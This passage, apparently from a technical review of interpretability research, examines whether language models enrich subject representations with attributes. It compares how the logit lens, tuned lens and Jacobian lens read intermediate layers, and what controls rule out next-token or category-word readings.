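The researchers found only prompt bias in 335 prompts, only name bias in 155 and both in 20, for a total of 510 out of 1,209. After they also removed subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views, about 478 prompts, or 40% of the data, remained as likely cases of exact recall. The filters detect that a shortcut was available, but the model may still have recalled the fact in many of the flagged cases. Some of the 478 may also be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact and the researchers could not check whether the model gave the same answer to a reworded prompt.

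Prompt bias has little direct effect on the attributes rate, because the candidate set doesn't depend on the question. Name bias matters more. If GPT-2 encodes little about Giuseppe Angeli except that his name sounds Italian, the projection could still return "Italy", "Italian" and "Rome". These would count as hits, because Wikipedia paragraphs about him would probably contain them. The model would then answer the prompt correctly and get a fairly high attributes rate just because the name sounds Italian.

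### Whether the representation tracks what the model knows

An outside check would compare readings with a separate measure of the model's knowledge. Gottesman and Geva (2024) come closest to this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They trained a simple predictor, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), to estimate how many questions about a subject a model will answer correctly, using only the subject representation.

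They took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions for each from entries in the Wikidata knowledge base. For George Washington, for instance, the questions cover his birthplace, religion and father, and Pythia 12B answers 67% of them correctly. That percentage is the target. To get the input, they ran the model on "This document describes George Washington" and took the vectors at the last subject token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up. KEEN computes a weighted sum of the input's features and squashes it into a number between 0 and 1:

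$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, $\theta$ the learned weights and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. Gottesman and Geva trained the weights on 65% of the subjects, used another 15% for tuning, and tested on the remaining 20%.

They compared three kinds of features: the vectors themselves, the logit-lens scores of every token in the vocabulary, and the scores of only 50 tokens that had large weights in the full-vocabulary version. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, with the subject's Wikipedia page views as a baseline.

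| Model | Page views | 50 token scores | All token scores | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that the predictions account for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Wikipedia page views, a measure of fame, account for less than 11% in every model. So the subject representation contains information about how accurate the model is on that subject, and fame explains only a small part of this. Representations from the first three layers gave clearly worse predictions than those from the upper layers, which is consistent with the attributes rate rising across layers.

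Features from the last attention sublayer at the same position did nearly as well as the subject representation, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.63.

The near-perfect match between the last two columns is less meaningful than it looks. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix linearly converts a vector of at most about 5,000 numbers into at least 30,000 token scores, so very little information is lost. A predictor that can weight all the token scores can therefore reproduce almost any weighted sum of the original vector's entries. Its success shows that the projection preserves the information, but a large random matrix would probably have preserved it too.

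The version with 50 tokens shows more about which words matter. In Pythia 12B, high scores for "Senator", "Players" and "Quantum" raise the prediction, and high scores for fragments and numbers such as "lys", "imi" and "16" lower it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the fragments score highly when the model has a gap in its knowledge and nothing meaningful to promote. That would support the idea behind the attributes rate, that a list full of related words is a sign of knowledge.

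Their examples also suggest a simpler explanation, that KEEN may have learned which types of subject the model is good at. Subjects with a high score for "Senator" in Pythia 12B include Rand Paul, who is a senator, and Beau Biden and Chelsea Clinton, who never were but each had a parent in the Senate. The model correctly answers 54% of the questions about Beau Biden and 58% of those about Chelsea Clinton, compared with 35% for the average subject. The token evidently marks a political topic, on which the model does well.

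A second experiment tested whether the score changes when the model's knowledge does. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Since fine-tuning doesn't change a subject's type, this is better evidence than the correlations were that KEEN detects knowledge about the individual subject.

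Accuracy on other subjects fell, while their KEEN scores stayed about the same. For 85 of these subjects, the researchers took intermediate representations from the fine-tuned model and inserted them near the end of the network, bypassing the layers in between. This restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The representations had apparently kept the information, but the later layers no longer turned it into correct answers. A measure of what the subject representation holds can therefore be accurate and still not match the model's answers.

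KEEN supports the claim that subject representations are informative, but it does not validate the attributes rate, which Gottesman and Geva never compute. They also state that KEEN can't identify specific facts. For example, it might predict 55% accuracy on questions about Napoleon without showing whether the model can name the military academy he attended. The direct test would correlate each subject's attributes rate with the model's accuracy on questions about that subject. Gottesman and Geva average 5.3 questions per subject, whereas each candidate set has a thousand or more entries, very few of which can be answers to questions that anyone could check.

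### Later uses of the metric

Few researchers have applied the attributes rate to newer models, even though the code is public and runs on a single GPU. According to Geva and colleagues' instructions, adapting the code to a different model requires only renaming some components and assembling a new set of prompts that the model answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues re-examined the account with better-sorted prompts, but concentrated on attention knockout and attribute extraction instead.

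Sharma and colleagues used the rate for a different purpose, to measure how much a model knows about a field such as artificial intelligence. They used technical terms such as "reinforcement learning" instead of names, and built the candidate sets from sentences in scientific papers. They removed stopwords and short tokens from the projected list before taking the top 50, so their rates are not directly comparable with ones from an unfiltered list.

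They then trained several copies of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B further, each on text from a different field. Copies trained on computational linguistics should answer questions about artificial intelligence better than copies trained on materials science. Scores on a reference test, with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4, followed the expected order. The attributes rate did not correlate with those scores in either model.

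This counts against the attributes rate as a general measure of knowledge, but only weakly against its use by Geva and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues computed it only at the last layer, where the projection is the model's prediction of the next token. After "reinforcement learning", a well-informed model may predict "algorithms" or "is" more confidently without necessarily predicting more technical vocabulary. They also correlated results across only a handful of copies of each model, and further training changed Llama-2-7B relatively little.

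They chose the last layer because they doubted that projections from the middle layers are comparable between architectures such as GPT-2, Llama and OLMo. The layer-by-layer rise to nearly 50% was found in GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and its size in current models is therefore unknown.

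## Choosing a lens for the earlier layers

The attributes rate rises with depth, but the logit lens also becomes more accurate with depth. The rise could mean that the layers add attributes to the subject representation gradually, or that they add them early, in a form the logit lens cannot read until later layers convert it.

### How a stored attribute can stay invisible

The logit lens finds a concept only if the layer stores it along roughly the same direction that the unembedding matrix uses for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to do this, while earlier layers can use whatever directions suit the computation that follows. The change in these directions from layer to layer is called representational drift.

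In the earlier worked example, layer 1 added $(0, 4, 0)$ to the vector at "Music", which raised the logit of "Apple" from −4 to 4. Suppose layer 1 instead stores the same fact along the third coordinate, by adding $(0, 0, 4)$. The vector becomes $(2, -2, 5)$. Layer 2 then moves the stored 4 from the third coordinate to the second and adds $(0, 4, 2)$ as before. Both versions of the model end with the vector $(2, 6, 3)$ and give the same output.

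| Logit-lens reading | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Apple", original model | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| Logit of "Apple", rotated model | −4 | −4 | 12 |
| Top token, original model | festival | song | Apple |
| Top token, rotated model | festival | festival | Apple |

In the rotated model, "Apple" still ranks last after layer 1, although that layer has already stored the fact that Apple owns Beats Music. Anyone who plotted the rank by layer would wrongly conclude that layer 2 looks up the owner.

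Belrose and colleagues found signs of drift in Pythia 12B. They computed the covariance matrix of the vectors at each layer, which records how the coordinates vary together, and compared the matrices. Two coordinates with unusually high variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. Without them, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses.

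Since the drift is mostly gradual, a lens fitted to one layer usually works almost as well on neighbouring layers. Drift therefore can't easily explain a jump in the attributes rate between two adjacent layers. It could much more easily explain a slow rise over dozens of layers, like the rise in the average curves for GPT-2 and GPT-J.

### Testing the reply to the "better fit" objection

Geva and colleagues base their reply on the low rate at the embeddings and the continued rise in the last few layers. The low rate at the embeddings does little to distinguish the two explanations, because a badly fitting lens would also produce it.

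GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens matches the coordinates at layer 0. The low rate there therefore shows that the tokens nearest to the name's last token are mostly unrelated to the subject. But the lens can match at layers 0 and 48 without matching in between, as in the rotated model above, which leaves the output's coordinates only in the middle layers.

GPT-J has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its lens is not tied to the embeddings at layer 0 as GPT-2's is. If the low scores at that layer were mainly due to the lens fitting poorly, GPT-J should probably score lower than GPT-2 there. It scores higher, which is mild evidence for Geva and colleagues' interpretation, although the two models differ in many other ways.

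Their point about the last layers has a different weakness. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that readings in the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switch from concepts to the predicted next token. If GPT-2 does the same, the attributes rate could rise there without any new attributes. The candidate set comes from Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the subject's name, so it includes many of the words that follow the name. A model that gets better at predicting the word after "Mark Messier" will score more hits for that reason alone. The enrichment account also doesn't require a late rise, because the attributes should be in place before the attention heads extract them.

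Comparing positions within one layer gives stronger evidence. The lens is the same for every position, so if late layers made it return encyclopedic words everywhere, the rate should rise about equally at all four positions that Geva and colleagues measured. It rises much more at the last subject token, so late readings contain something specific to that position. But the model could have added it many layers before the lens could read it. Testing this requires a lens that corrects for drift.

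### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens for this purpose. It applies a learned map to the vector before the final normalisation:

$$z^{\ell} = U\,N(A_\ell\, x_s^{\ell} + c_\ell)$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $N$ is the final normalisation, as in the logit lens. Each layer has its own square matrix $A_\ell$, which can undo a rotation, and its own vector $c_\ell$, which approximates what the later layers add on average. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $c_\ell$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

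To train the map, Belrose and colleagues run the model on ordinary text and compare two next-token distributions: $p$, the model's actual output, and $q_\ell$, the output of the lens at layer $\ell$. They adjust the map to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. Training starts from the identity and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The model's own weights stay fixed.

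This extra work is most worthwhile for models where the logit lens fails. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. For "Joe Montana", the lens might return "Montana" through much of the network, whatever else the vector encodes. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens is biased towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the model's average output. In most layers, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens.

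A lens that predicts the next token well may still be unsuitable for testing enrichment, which is a claim about individual layers. The map for layer 3 learns to predict the output of the last layer, so it can pick up associations that the model itself computes only at layer 20. Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output, rather than on correct answers, gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned. This is true of the model as a whole, but it doesn't prevent the map for an early layer from learning what later layers compute.

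Suppose that after layer 3 the vector for "Mark Messier" identifies the name but has no hockey content yet. Training could still fit the map to predict hockey words from vectors like this one. In the larger GPT-2, each map $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries. That is too few to store every fact about every subject, but it might be enough to store general topic words, which also raise the attributes rate.

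The tuned lens can also hide attributes. The most likely tokens after "Beats Music" include "is" and a comma, so a lens trained on next tokens should learn to rank these above "Apple", even when "Apple" is clearly present in the vector.

In the rotated model, a suitable map reproduces the final vector exactly from the vector after layer 1. With this map, the tuned lens gives "Apple" a logit of 12 after layer 1. This logit correctly reflects the fact that layer 1 stored, but it also includes the contribution that layer 2 has not yet made.

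### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, based the Jacobian lens on how the output responds to small changes in an intermediate vector. Let $\delta$ be a small change to the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The remaining layers carry the change forward, and attention spreads it to later positions. At each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, the final vector changes by approximately

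$$\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_{t}^{\ell}}\,\delta$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in final coordinate $i$ per unit of change in coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$.

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because the model is nonlinear. To keep only the effects that hold across contexts, Gurnee and colleagues average it:

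$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, over every starting position $t$, and over the present and all later positions $t'$. The reading then uses the model's own final steps:

$$z^{\ell} = U\,N(J_\ell\, x_s^{\ell})$$

There is no constant term, and nobody trains the matrix to match an output.

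In the rotated model, the derivative of layer 2 shows that an increase in the third coordinate becomes an equal increase in the second. If this holds in every context, the Jacobian lens converts the vector after layer 1 from $(2, -2, 5)$ to $(2, 3, 0)$. "Apple" then has a logit of 6 and moves from last place to second, behind "song" with 7. In the original model, where layer 1 used the output's coordinates, "Apple" had a logit of 4 at this point. So the Jacobian lens recovers roughly what layer 1 stored, without the 8 that layer 2 adds.

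The Jacobian lens also helps with reading subjects because it averages over later positions. "Apple" is unlikely directly after "Beats Music", but the vector at "Music" can make it more likely several words later, and the average includes that effect.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per coordinate of the residual stream for each prompt. For the larger GPT-2, that means 1.6 million passes with 1,000 prompts and 16,000 with ten. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses. After fitting, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code, unlike the formula, skips the first 16 positions of every prompt, because attention treats them atypically and they distort the average.

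### What the three lenses recover at each depth

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. For each prompt, the model must compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, several languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The researchers read one position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

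The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets is an uninformative full stop or line break. The token after a subject's name is often uninformative too, so the tuned lens may also do badly at the end of the name.

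One example shows the tuned lens skipping to the final answer. The answer to the prompt is "red", and the unstated intermediate step is "Mars". With the Jacobian lens, the top token changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returns "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and shows "Mars" only at lower ranks.

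The scores alone are not enough to choose a lens for the earlier layers, because they count a concept as recovered if the lens finds it at any layer. If a concept is still present late in the network, the logit lens can find it there. A layer-by-layer comparison of the lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more useful. The last two columns of the table convert the depths into layers of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied.

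| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What the lenses return | GPT-2 (48 layers) | GPT-J (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | No lens gives meaningful readings | 1–16 | 1–9 |
| About 38–58% | The Jacobian lens recovers intermediate concepts, and the logit lens mostly does not | 18–28 | 11–16 |
| About 62–92% | The logit lens recovers them too, while the tuned lens still favours the output | 30–44 | 17–26 |
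| Last few layers | All three return the next token | 45–48 | 27–28 |

In the lists for Mark Messier, hockey words take over between layers 25 and 35 of GPT-2 and between layers 13 and 17 of GPT-J. Converted to relative depth, both ranges include the point, about 60%, at which the logit lens starts to work in Claude. The match may be a coincidence, since the 60% figure comes from a very different model, but we would also expect it if the hockey content were present in earlier layers and the lens could not read it there.

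In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues traced this apparent advantage almost entirely to the constant $c_\ell$. When they removed it, the two lenses gave nearly identical readings. The matrix $A_\ell$ had stayed close to the identity, so the tuned lens was applying the same adjustment to every vector.

These boundaries vary between models. In Zahedi and colleagues' test on Gemma-3-4B, the Jacobian lens worked from around layer 7 of 34, well within the first third. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports mixed results for image patches that an adapter feeds into language models. In one large model, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer onwards. In two Qwen models, it distinguished them weakly and became worse with depth, and the logit lens worked better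 in the late layers.

Researchers have modified the Jacobian lens for earlier layers. One variant, the R-lens, keeps the model's forward computation but changes the rules for computing derivatives. For example, it can treat the divisor in a normalisation step as a constant (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). According to *U-Space* (2026), this limits the build-up of errors and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. A further refinement, the J++-lens, averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar vectors, then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps in labelled tasks. This may improve the readings, but it makes the lens depend on the choice of tasks as well as on the model.

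### Regression and derivative

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, suggests why a derivative would reveal intermediate concepts that a trained map misses. Its example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In the reviewer's account, the model looks up many facts at "Jordan", including "basketball" and "Chicago", before anything in the prompt indicates that the sport will matter. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan", but it affects the output later, at "of". The derivative of that later output should therefore point along the direction that stores "basketball".

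A regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer is in a given state, including whatever the later layers tend to compute from that state. A derivative instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further nonlinear computation, so it should stay closer to what the earlier layer's vector already contains.

A lens fitted by regression can show an attribute before the model has looked it up. Suppose one coordinate of an early vector is 2 for Beats Music and 0 for a rival company, and a later layer adds 4 to the logit of "Apple" whenever this coordinate exceeds 1. The early vector identifies the company, but the model has not yet looked up its owner. A regression line through the two cases has a slope of 2, so it assigns Beats Music the full 4 points for "Apple" at the early layer. A lens based on the derivative shows nothing, because a tiny change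 to 0 or 2 does not cross the threshold and the derivative is therefore zero in both cases.

The contrast depends on how the values are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies Charles Stein's theorem that the average derivative equals the slope of the best least-squares regression if the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If we replaced the two values in the example with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread, many cases would lie close to the threshold, and the regression slope and the average derivative would both be about 1.6. Using the average derivative would then no longer prevent us from reading the owner too early.

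Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. This supports the reviewer's distinction, since the two methods can differ only if the theorem's conditions fail. (The tuned lens also differs from a least-squares regression in its training objective and its focus on the next token.) In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian values are both larger in earlier layers. The average derivative is therefore a poor summary of those layers, which fits their noisy readings.

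Even a perfect derivative would not distinguish an attribute stored in the subject representation from one that a later attention head supplies. Once its attention weights are fixed, a head applies a linear map to the vectors it reads. If that map turns the identity of Beats Music into "Apple", the Jacobian includes this step, and the lens could show "Apple" at "Music" before any layer has added it there. This is a realistic possibility, because Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link the subject to the attribute in 30% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39% of GPT-J's. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to build a map for a single relation that takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet".

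Gurnee and colleagues tested one variant of the lens that excludes effects on other positions and another that includes only effects on later positions. If "Apple" appeared only with the second variant, later attention might be supplying it. This would not be conclusive, because the model could also store the attribute in a form meant for later positions.

The reviewer's explanation also assumes that "Jordan" carries the looked-up facts. It gives a reason to expect the lens to work if enrichment occurs, but not independent evidence that enrichment occurs.

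### A test on GPT-2 in which the logit lens won

The Jacobian lens has done badly in GPT-2, the model family behind much of the original evidence. An independent tester fitted it to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the token the model went on to predict, over 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two lenses were within one rank of each other. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's median rank for the predicted token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was 43rd or better at every layer.

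One could reply that the Jacobian lens does not aim to recover the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude as the GPT-2 test found: through most of the network, the Jacobian lens's readings were further from the model's next-token distribution than the logit lens's readings were.

The reply does not account for all the results. The tester also scored the lenses on the few tokens after that, which the Jacobian lens should predict better, but it did worse there too. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, still far worse than the logit lens.

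Neither measure tests whether a lens recovers attributes, since most of the next few words in a text are not attributes of anything. The models are also much smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used. But the results are a reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens is better for GPT-2, where the logit lens works unusually well. The reviewer reproduced the multilingual and typing-error results in Qwen 3.6 27B but not the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities.

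### Frequent words in early readings

When an early vector contains little that a lens can decode, common words tend to fill the list. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to track the top token at each layer for text from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with about a third at the last. Roughly 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed a similar pattern.

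Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it. To check that the lens was not responsible, they trained versions of it in which the most frequent token affected the updates a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early layers. This does not fully answer the concern, because the lens is trained to match a whole distribution, in which common tokens usually have some probability even where another token comes next. If an early vector is nearly useless to the lens, the best constant guess is the average distribution of next tokens, which the constant $c_\ell$ can supply. Gurnee and colleagues' finding about this constant suggests that the frequent words may come from the lens rather than from a guess by the model.

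The logit lens has a similar bias in GPT-2 small. The final steps add a fixed amount to each token's logit, and that amount has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the tester removed this amount, the right next token's typical rank at the start of the network fell from 43rd to 910th, so most of the lens's apparent accuracy there came from favouring common words.

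The effect of such a bias on the attributes rate depends on the filter. Removing stopwords deletes most of the ten most frequent tokens but leaves the ordinary words that many candidate sets share, so an early reading that reflects only word frequency can still match some candidates.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* shows one way to correct for a lens that favors one word regardless of the input. The test counts how often "dog" outscores "cat" on patches that show dogs, then subtracts how often it does so on patches that show cats. The correction mattered because, with the logit lens, "dog" also outscored "cat" on cat patches until about layer 45. For subjects, a researcher could check that "hockey" scores higher than "football" for Mark Messier and lower for Joe Montana.

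The Jacobian lens also needs such a correction. In Qwen3.5-4B, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

### Measuring the attributes rate with other lenses

Apparently no one has published an attributes rate for either the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens. The nearest measurement is in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It records how often a relevant entity is among the top 100 tokens of the Jacobian lens and subtracts the rate for a control entity. The models' vocabularies have between about 128,000 and 262,000 tokens, so this cutoff keeps 0.04 to 0.08% of the vocabulary, which is stricter than the 0.1% kept by a cutoff of 50 tokens in GPT-2. But *Silent Dissent* applies the lens at the last token of the prompt, where the request has already shaped the vector,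 and looks for one known entity instead of a broad set of attributes.

The same approach would work at the last subject token, with the attributes of a similar subject as the control. In GPT-2, the most informative range would be roughly layers 18 to 28. If the Jacobian lens gave a high rate there and the logit lens did not, drift would explain much of the later rise, and enrichment would happen earlier than the published curve suggests. If both curves rose together between layers 25 and 35, those layers would more likely be adding the attributes. The Jacobian lens may not work well in GPT-2, so the experiment should first confirm that the lens can recover known concepts there. Gurnee and colleagues' prompt sets would need easier questions for this check.

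Even if the Jacobian lens gives a high rate, most of the words it counts could be topic words. Ostrow and colleagues show that the average favours directions whose effects are strong, steady across later positions and similar in different contexts. The general topic of a text usually has such effects. "Hockey" can influence almost any sentence that follows Messier's name, whereas a particular team matters in only a few. The averaging is therefore likely to favour "hockey" even if the subject representation holds both.

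Above about 60% of a model's depth, the logit lens is usually a reasonable first choice, because it needs no setup and gives similar readings to the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is most useful in the layers just below that. The tuned lens is useful for studying how the next-token prediction develops, but it is poor evidence for claims about stored attributes. In the first third of the network, where much of the proposed enrichment would take place, a word list from any of the three is weak evidence unless the lens has been tested successfully at that depth in the same model.

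## Ruling out readings that only look like enrichment

Even when a lens suits its layer, we can't tell from the words alone why it returns them. If it returns "hockey" and "NHL" at the last token of "Mark Messier", the model may have retrieved facts about him. But the words may also be predictions of upcoming text, general associations with athletes, inferences from the form of the name, or copies from earlier in the prompt.

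### Words that are about to appear

Some likely continuations of a name also count as attributes, unlike the "3" after "Iron Man". GPT-J's list for Joe Montana includes "throws", which suits a quarterback but is also a plausible next word.

The model's next-token distribution at the last subject token, which the same run provides, can serve as a control. If a word that ranks high in a middle layer also has a high probability in the output, the reading may be an early version of that prediction. If the word has a low probability in the output, it is a better candidate for a stored attribute. The attributes rate can also be measured on the output. If it were 45% there and 48% at layer 40 (invented numbers), the layer-40 list would be little evidence of anything beyond next-token prediction.

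This control covers only one token, and a vector can also help to predict later ones. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how well later tokens can be predicted from a single vector in GPT-J. They took the vector at one position of an ordinary text, inserted it into an unrelated prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue. With their best method, which used ten trained vectors as the prompt, the model correctly gave the token after the next one in 48.4% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only word-pair frequencies. Accuracy on that token was highest around layer 14 of 28, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. In the same model, hockey words come to dominate Messier's list between layers 13 and 17, so some of them could anticipate later text.

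The experiment doesn't show that the later words were already in the vector. The remaining layers still run after the insertion and can retrieve information. For "Marty McFly from", the method begins to return a film at about layer 6, but the 22 layers above it may be making the connection. Pal and colleagues also gave the model the real tokens in between, which probably explains why accuracy with ordinary written prompts rose with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%.

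In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with the entity lens, a Jacobian lens they fitted to subjects of one type, such as people or countries. They also had the model write freely after openings such as "Mark Messier is best known for" and checked whether the right answer to a given question appeared in the text. Across 14 relations, the more often the answers appeared in free text, the more often they tended to be in the lens's top five (a rank correlation of 0.57). A city's country appeared 96% of the time in free text and 71% in the lens, while a person's father appeared 11% and 1% of the time. Rohweder and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens works, but it is also what one would expect if the lens showed what the model is likely to write next about the subject.

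One could reply that continuation and enrichment are compatible, since training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. If the vector at "Messier" holds "hockey", it presumably does so because that helped predict the next word or a later one. Anticipating later text may be why models look up attributes at all.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons a model might compute features at "Messier" that help at later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless at "Messier" and stores it for later. With "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. To compare the two, they trained models in which errors on later tokens could not change what the model computes at earlier positions, which rules out pre-caching. In a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, this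 raised the loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, while a model that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, ruling out pre-caching raised the loss more as the models got larger.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found more support for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2 2B. The features most useful for predicting tokens up to five positions ahead tended to be those that mainly affect the next token. But pre-caching mattered much more in their tiny models trained on children's stories, where preventing it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29.

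A subject's vector may carry attributes because they help the model predict later text. A vector that helps the model write "NHL" twenty words later still carries information about the NHL. But if most attributes are there for this reason, the model should store mainly what text about a subject usually goes on to mention. A founding date that few texts mention might be missing from the subject representation even if the model can give it when asked. So this explanation is compatible with an enriched subject, but it casts doubt on the idea that the model loads everything it knows about the subject in advance.

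### Words that fit the whole category

Some of Geva and colleagues' examples suggest that layers write category words. An MLP output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and Geva and colleagues projected the vectors with the largest contributions in GPT-2's first 20 layers onto the vocabulary. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one such vector in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. For the Acura ILX, a compact car, a vector in layer 19 promotes "truck", "motorcycle" and "streetcar". These examples were picked by hand, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

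A mismatched-subject control measures how much of the attributes rate comes from such words. The researcher scores one subject's projected list against the candidate sets of other subjects. The numbers below are invented, for a list of 50 tokens read at "Mark Messier".

| Candidate set | Hits | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Messier | 26 | 52% |
| Brett Hull, another ice hockey player | 20 | 40% |
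| Joe Montana, an American football player | 13 | 26% |
| Sukarno, a politician | 7 | 14% |

With these numbers, the list scores 14% against a subject who has almost nothing in common with Messier. Being an athlete accounts for another 12 points and being a hockey player for another 14. Only the last 12 points, or six tokens, would be evidence of anything specific to Messier.

Larger candidate sets produce more hits, so it helps to trim all sets to the same size. Another solution is to score both players' lists against both sets. Let $r_{MH}$ be the score of Messier's list against Hull's set, and name the other three scores in the same way. The average advantage of the right set over the wrong one is then

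$$E = \frac{(r_{MM} - r_{MH}) + (r_{HH} - r_{HM})}{2}$$

If Hull's list scored 50% against his own set and 44% against Messier's, the result would be $(12 + 6)/2 = 9$ points. If Messier's set were larger and this added the same amount to both scores that use it, $r_{MM}$ and $r_{HM}$, the addition would cancel out.

The control can also remove too much. Like Messier, Wayne Gretzky played for the Oilers and the Rangers, so using Gretzky's set would count two of Messier's teams as category words. A good comparison subject is of the same type and about as famous, but differs in the attributes of interest.

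Geva and colleagues report no such control. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of why irrelevant text makes models less accurate. In five models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared how strongly MLP outputs at the subject support its own attributes with how strongly they support another subject's. The outputs favoured the subject's own attributes, so the MLPs do not promote the same encyclopedic words for every subject.

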